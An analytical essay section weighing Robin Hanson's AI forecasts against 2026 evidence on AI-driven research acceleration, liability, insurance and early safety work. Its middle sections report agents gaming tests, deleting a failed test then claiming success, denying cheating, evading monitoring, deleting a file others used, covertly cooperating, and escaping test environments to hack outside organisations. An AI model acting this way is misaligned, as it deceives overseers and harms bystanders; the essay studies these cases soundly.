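Hanson told Shapira he would watch for two signs, faster job automation and rising revenue at the companies that supply it. Revenue has clearly risen, but the evidence of faster automation is weaker. In October 2026 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models earned 65% of the marks on average, so someone would still have to find and fix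 the parts that fell short. Hong and her co-writers also think that AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its test scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

A lack of trust also slows adoption. Pethokoukis argued in May 2026 that another AI record for working without supervision would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

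In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on delays like these. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products from those methods, and the adoption of the products by people and firms. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that the economy changes only when adoption is well advanced, which they expect to take decades. Their account resembles Hanson's default scenario in rejecting a fast takeoff and drawing on earlier technologies. Unlike him, they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They also expect people to remain in control, with more and more human jobs consisting of supervising AI, whereas Hanson expects artificial minds to run the world eventually.

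The record since 2025 fits their distinction better than it fits Hanson's original forecast. He wrote that AI's abilities would not increase faster than customers could usefully apply them, but for much ordinary office work they seem to have done so. Slow adoption protects jobs for a while, but it also lets unused ability accumulate, so a firm that finally learns to trust AI may adopt several years' progress at once. Hanson counts on ordinary use to reveal problems early, but systems that nobody yet uses for important work will reveal few. AI companies themselves are among the fastest adopters.

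### Signs of a coming jump

Foom depends on a loop in which AI improves AI, and until recently the evidence for that loop was mostly theoretical. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked for eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

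Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5–2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

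A doubling in the pace of progress may understate how much AI is contributing. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, works backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods must account for the whole speedup. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

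Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so that

speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and labour alone must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which leads her to a present figure of perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve. If better models go on to speed up research further, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A different split between labour and computing power would change the result a good deal, and if experiments turn out to be the scarce input, extra labour will bring less and less.

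An Epoch AI experiment from the same season suggests the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models wrote misleading accounts of their results. Newer models that probably knew the published technique from their training data still failed to match it.

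These findings are compatible because AI can multiply the output of good researchers long before it can replace them. METR studied a company in which people choose the questions and AI does much of the work, while Epoch tested models working without human help. Some of the company's AI is also more advanced than anything Owen and Bye could test. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test covers a single invention, so it is weak evidence about how far off full automation is.

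For Hanson, the important question is whether the gains stay with one company. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic is leaving everyone else behind. So there is now good evidence for one part of foom, AI that speeds up AI research, but very little for the part in which a small project outruns the world. The acceleration surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

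### Forecasts, and a bet

Hanson's estimate of a century or more assumed a constant pace and relied on a few veterans' guesses at how far their fields had come toward human-level AI. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch's finding that the best models improved twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but warns that the earlier data are sparse. METR estimates a further doubling of the pace at one company. If both applied to Hanson's measure, the whole distance would take 50 to 100 years instead of 200 to 400. Even then, his method gives a long wait, because the result depends almost entirely on the veterans' original guesses. Nobody has found a way to check what percentage of the distance to human-level AI a field has covered.

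Other forecasters expect a much shorter wait, but their estimates have shifted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for a demanding version of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Early in 2026 forecasts moved earlier again, and many experts began to predict that AI would soon drive its own rapid improvement. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, 90% of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040. The organisers recruited mainly from followers of an AI newsletter, so this is the view of people who already took short timelines seriously.

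Kokotajlo's record is better than Hanson's so far. He sketched a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like" for Hanson in which AI began to speed up research from about 2027, and the speed-up has arrived slightly early. Mowshowitz judges that METR's result is several months ahead even of *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write. But Kokotajlo and Hanson disagreed over whether a coalition of AIs would take control of the world's future after the speed-up, and Kokotajlo did not predict that this would happen by now.

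A wager from August 2026 will test whether AI's economic effects are gradual. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% within a year, after inflation. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and they include only humans in the population.

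Such growth would count more against Hanson's dates than against his view of how AI will spread, because he has always thought that AI could produce an explosion in growth shared among many firms and countries. At 15% a year, income per person would double in about five years, far slower than the doubling every few months he expects once AI runs the economy.

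## Did problems appear in time to be dealt with, and was early safety work useful?

Hanson's advice to wait depends on AI causing small, recognisable problems before it causes large ones. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that most problems are like car crashes, which are frequent and local enough for people to learn from real cases. He agreed that a few problems are exceptions, and thought the main question about AI risk was how many AI problems would be exceptions too. In 2022 there were few real cases to learn from, and Hanson wrote that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". No AI system is known to have attempted one since. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now misbehave often enough for researchers to count the cases.

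### What has gone wrong so far

Much of the counting concerns cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats when it gets a good score, or appears to have finished, without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

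Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users. Its automatic classifier rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so the collection is a better guide to the kinds of harm than to how common they are.

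The most serious cases came in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked four outside organisations.

Hanson can fairly say he predicted this. The failures are concrete, most are small, and engineers can study them in working systems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Competition may help too, since customers can now compare suppliers. The seven models that cheat least in Gray Swan's tests all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models, so greater ability doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

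The same studies also suggest that control is lagging behind ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Training seems to suppress cheating mainly where an honest solution is within reach, and people will want to give future systems even harder tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials are a bigger problem for Hanson's argument than the cheating, because he relies on owners to notice when a system stops serving them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found that models which learned to cheat in training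 went on to misbehave in worse ways.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents had been cooperating covertly before the July attack, which is a little evidence that AIs would work together against people's wishes. Because the agents all belonged to one company, their cooperation supports Kokotajlo's point about copies of the same model, but it is much weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would form a coalition.

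A low rate of cheating can still add up to many incidents. At Astra's rate, a firm that ran 10,000 tasks like Gray Swan's each day would see about 80 cases of cheating daily, though real tasks probably offer fewer temptations than the test scenarios. Total harm will fall only if the rate falls faster than the use of agents and the importance of their work grow. The first problems appeared early enough for people to study them, but nobody yet knows whether people will solve them in time.

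### Harm without an accident

Some harms might never produce an incident to study. In September 2026 the economist Roger Myerson, who shared the Nobel prize in 2007, argued that people should try to understand AI's possible effects before it is too late to prevent the harmful ones. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with earlier technologies, as Hanson does, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Motors replaced muscles, and electric communication made human brains more useful, so a large class of educated people emerged in the twentieth century to process information for big organisations. Myerson thinks this class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace those people, which would let a few people run much larger organisations.

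If Myerson is right, the damage would come through many sensible decisions to cut costs, none of which would look like a failure. The people with the most reason to object would lose influence as it happened. Myerson suggests a tax on AI to subsidise human education, and wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. He calls all current predictions informed speculation. His essay does not show that research on controlling AI should have started early, but it does identify a kind of harm for which waiting to see concrete problems is a poor plan.

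### Who pays when control fails?

Hanson proposed liability insurance as the remedy for accidents that hurt bystanders. The break-ins of 2026 are a fair test of this proposal, because the developers lost control of their agents, which harmed outsiders.

In the United States, the victim of an AI accident can usually sue for negligence, but must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), though the victim must still prove both.

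A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the nonprofit claims it had to divert its own work to respond to the incident. It wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California's attorney general also sued in November. He wants the company to change its practices and pay penalties based on what it earned from the riskiest parts of its business, according to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem other developers share. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing investigations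 that could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests.

In Hanson's account, the developer's insurer compensates the victim, and the prospect of higher premiums makes the developer careful. So far, most of the pressure on AI companies has come from officials and campaigners, who are trying to change the companies' behaviour before a larger loss occurs. Courts may take years to settle who owes what. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

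Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times had reported two months earlier that several large insurers wanted regulators' permission for exclusions of their own. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one AI system that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom come true together, so shared faults are again the problem. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, and they may sell more as they collect data on claims, as Hanson would expect in a new market.

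Nuclear power, one of Hanson's examples, shows how much help such a market can need. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, so Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Insurance made the industry possible, but the public carried the risk of the worst accidents.

Hanson has since proposed a stronger rule. In a 2023 post called "Foom Liability" he suggested that developers should carry insurance and pay extra damages when an accident resembles the early stages of a foom:

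damages = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a minimum amount, *F* is a number greater than one, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, careless monitoring by the owner and theft of other people's property. If an AI did $10 million of damage, four signs contributed, *M* was negligible and *F* was 2, the developer would owe $160 million. The rule would make companies pay for near misses while they are still able to, which ordinary liability does badly. But somebody would have to pass it before the near misses happen, so the proposal itself supports doing some work early.

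Other proposals would make developers pay more. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this standard to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) gave the economic reason for such rules, arguing that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm it does, while competition pushes them to build more powerful systems anyway. Hanson's remedy could still work for ordinary accidents, but the law and the insurance market were not ready when the first serious ones happened.

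### What did the early research produce?

The best case for work done before 2022 is a method for learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, partly with safety in mind. They wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a score. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a total score *R* that predicts these choices:

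probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

The first system then practises to earn high scores from the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

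Early safety research therefore produced something the industry needed five years later. Hanson can answer that Christiano's team was working with real systems that could already play video games. He had told AI Impacts that it was a fine time to work on problems people already faced, such as computer security and fake videos. Other researchers had also trained systems on human preferences before 2017, and companies that wanted useful chatbots would probably have developed the method even if no one had worried about AI risk.

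Safety researchers also recognised early that AI systems could cheat. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed reward hacking by name in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In 2017 a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A decade after the 2016 paper, the problem remains unsolved. This could mean that the early work achieved little, or that the problem takes more than ten years to solve, in which case starting later would have been worse.

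The work of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much more abstract. Its researchers studied, for example, how an ideal agent should reason about mathematics it has not yet worked out. In 2017 the institute began a new programme that it kept mostly private, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this programme had "largely failed". In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It now wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

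The institute's experience supports Hanson's doubts about safety work done without a particular design to examine. Both the institute and Christiano's team were working in 2017, so comparing them suggests that the kind of work mattered more than when it was done. But the institute gave up on solving the problem in time, and never concluded, as Hanson did, that the problem could wait.

### Did the warnings start the race?

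Early warnings may also have made the danger arrive sooner. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the following year, largely because he feared what Google might do with AGI. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI.

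Altman has a motive to portray his critics as his inspiration, but the history largely supports him. How much the warnings mattered is harder to judge. Neural networks began winning image recognition contests by large margins in 2012, and faster chips were making them cheaper to train. Google, Meta and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to pursue AI regardless of the warnings. The warnings probably changed who led the race, and may have started it a few years sooner.

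Even a few years would matter to the case for early work. The usual comparison between spending now and saving for later assumes that early spending does at least a little good. If early spending helped create three of the leading AI companies, some of it may have done harm. But people who worry about AI risk now hold senior positions in those companies, and a race among companies with no such people might have been more dangerous.

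### Could the field have started later?

AI safety took roughly eight years to grow from a handful of people to several hundred. Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, but the field remained tiny until Bostrom's book and the first large research grants in 2014 and 2015. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety full time in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025. Hanson's rule is that work should start as far ahead of the need as the field takes to build. If the world began to need the field in 2026, the right starting date by that rule was about 2018, a year before he said it was too early.

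By a rough calculation, waiting until 2022 might have left the field much smaller. McAleese's figures imply that it grew by about 40% a year. At that rate, a field that started in 2022 with the dozen people Hanson thought might be enough would have had about 46 by 2026, and one that started with 100, his more generous figure, would have had about 385. The actual field would have about 1,500 if it kept growing at that pace. But a small field can grow faster than a large one when money is plentiful and the problem is obvious. Many researchers joined from other parts of machine learning after ChatGPT appeared, and some needed only a year or two to become productive. If the field had started late, the main shortage would have been experienced people to train and direct newcomers.

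Saved money would not have been enough to hire the same people as easily later. Ordinary interest would have added only about a fifth in four years, while competition made AI researchers much more expensive. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. Hanson has a good reply, which is that a careful saver could have invested in companies that would profit if AI arrived early. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, rose about twelvefold between June 2022 and the end of 2025. Such a fund grows most when AI arrives early, which is also when people need the money soonest, and it would have paid for many researchers even at the higher salaries.

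Knowledge is a more mixed case. Most of what researchers know about language models comes from studying models built after 2022, so a later start would have lost little of it. The organisations that collect such knowledge are harder to replace. In 2019 Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that it might be time to set up a tracking system, which would tell people when AI was close enough to justify building a safety field. The early field, which he thought premature, has since supplied much of that system. METR now comes close to being one, and it grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded in 2021.

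### Did early alarm discredit later alarm?

Hanson feared that the public would stop listening, and compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that its time had come. His fear had some basis. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model very weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, no disaster followed, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. In a speech at an international summit in 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and urged governments to embrace AI.

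The wider public seems to have become more worried. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% in 2025. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action when the break-ins became known in 2026. The Pew surveys measure concern about AI in general, including jobs and privacy, so they don't prove that people believe the warnings about losing control. But they make it unlikely that the public has stopped listening.

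Hanson thought that a hundred experts would keep their credibility more easily than a movement with 100,000 fans. His example was computer security, whose experts give careful warnings and are roughly right. He added that most firms ignore these warnings because of more immediate business concerns. A quieter AI safety movement might have been more credible but less influential.
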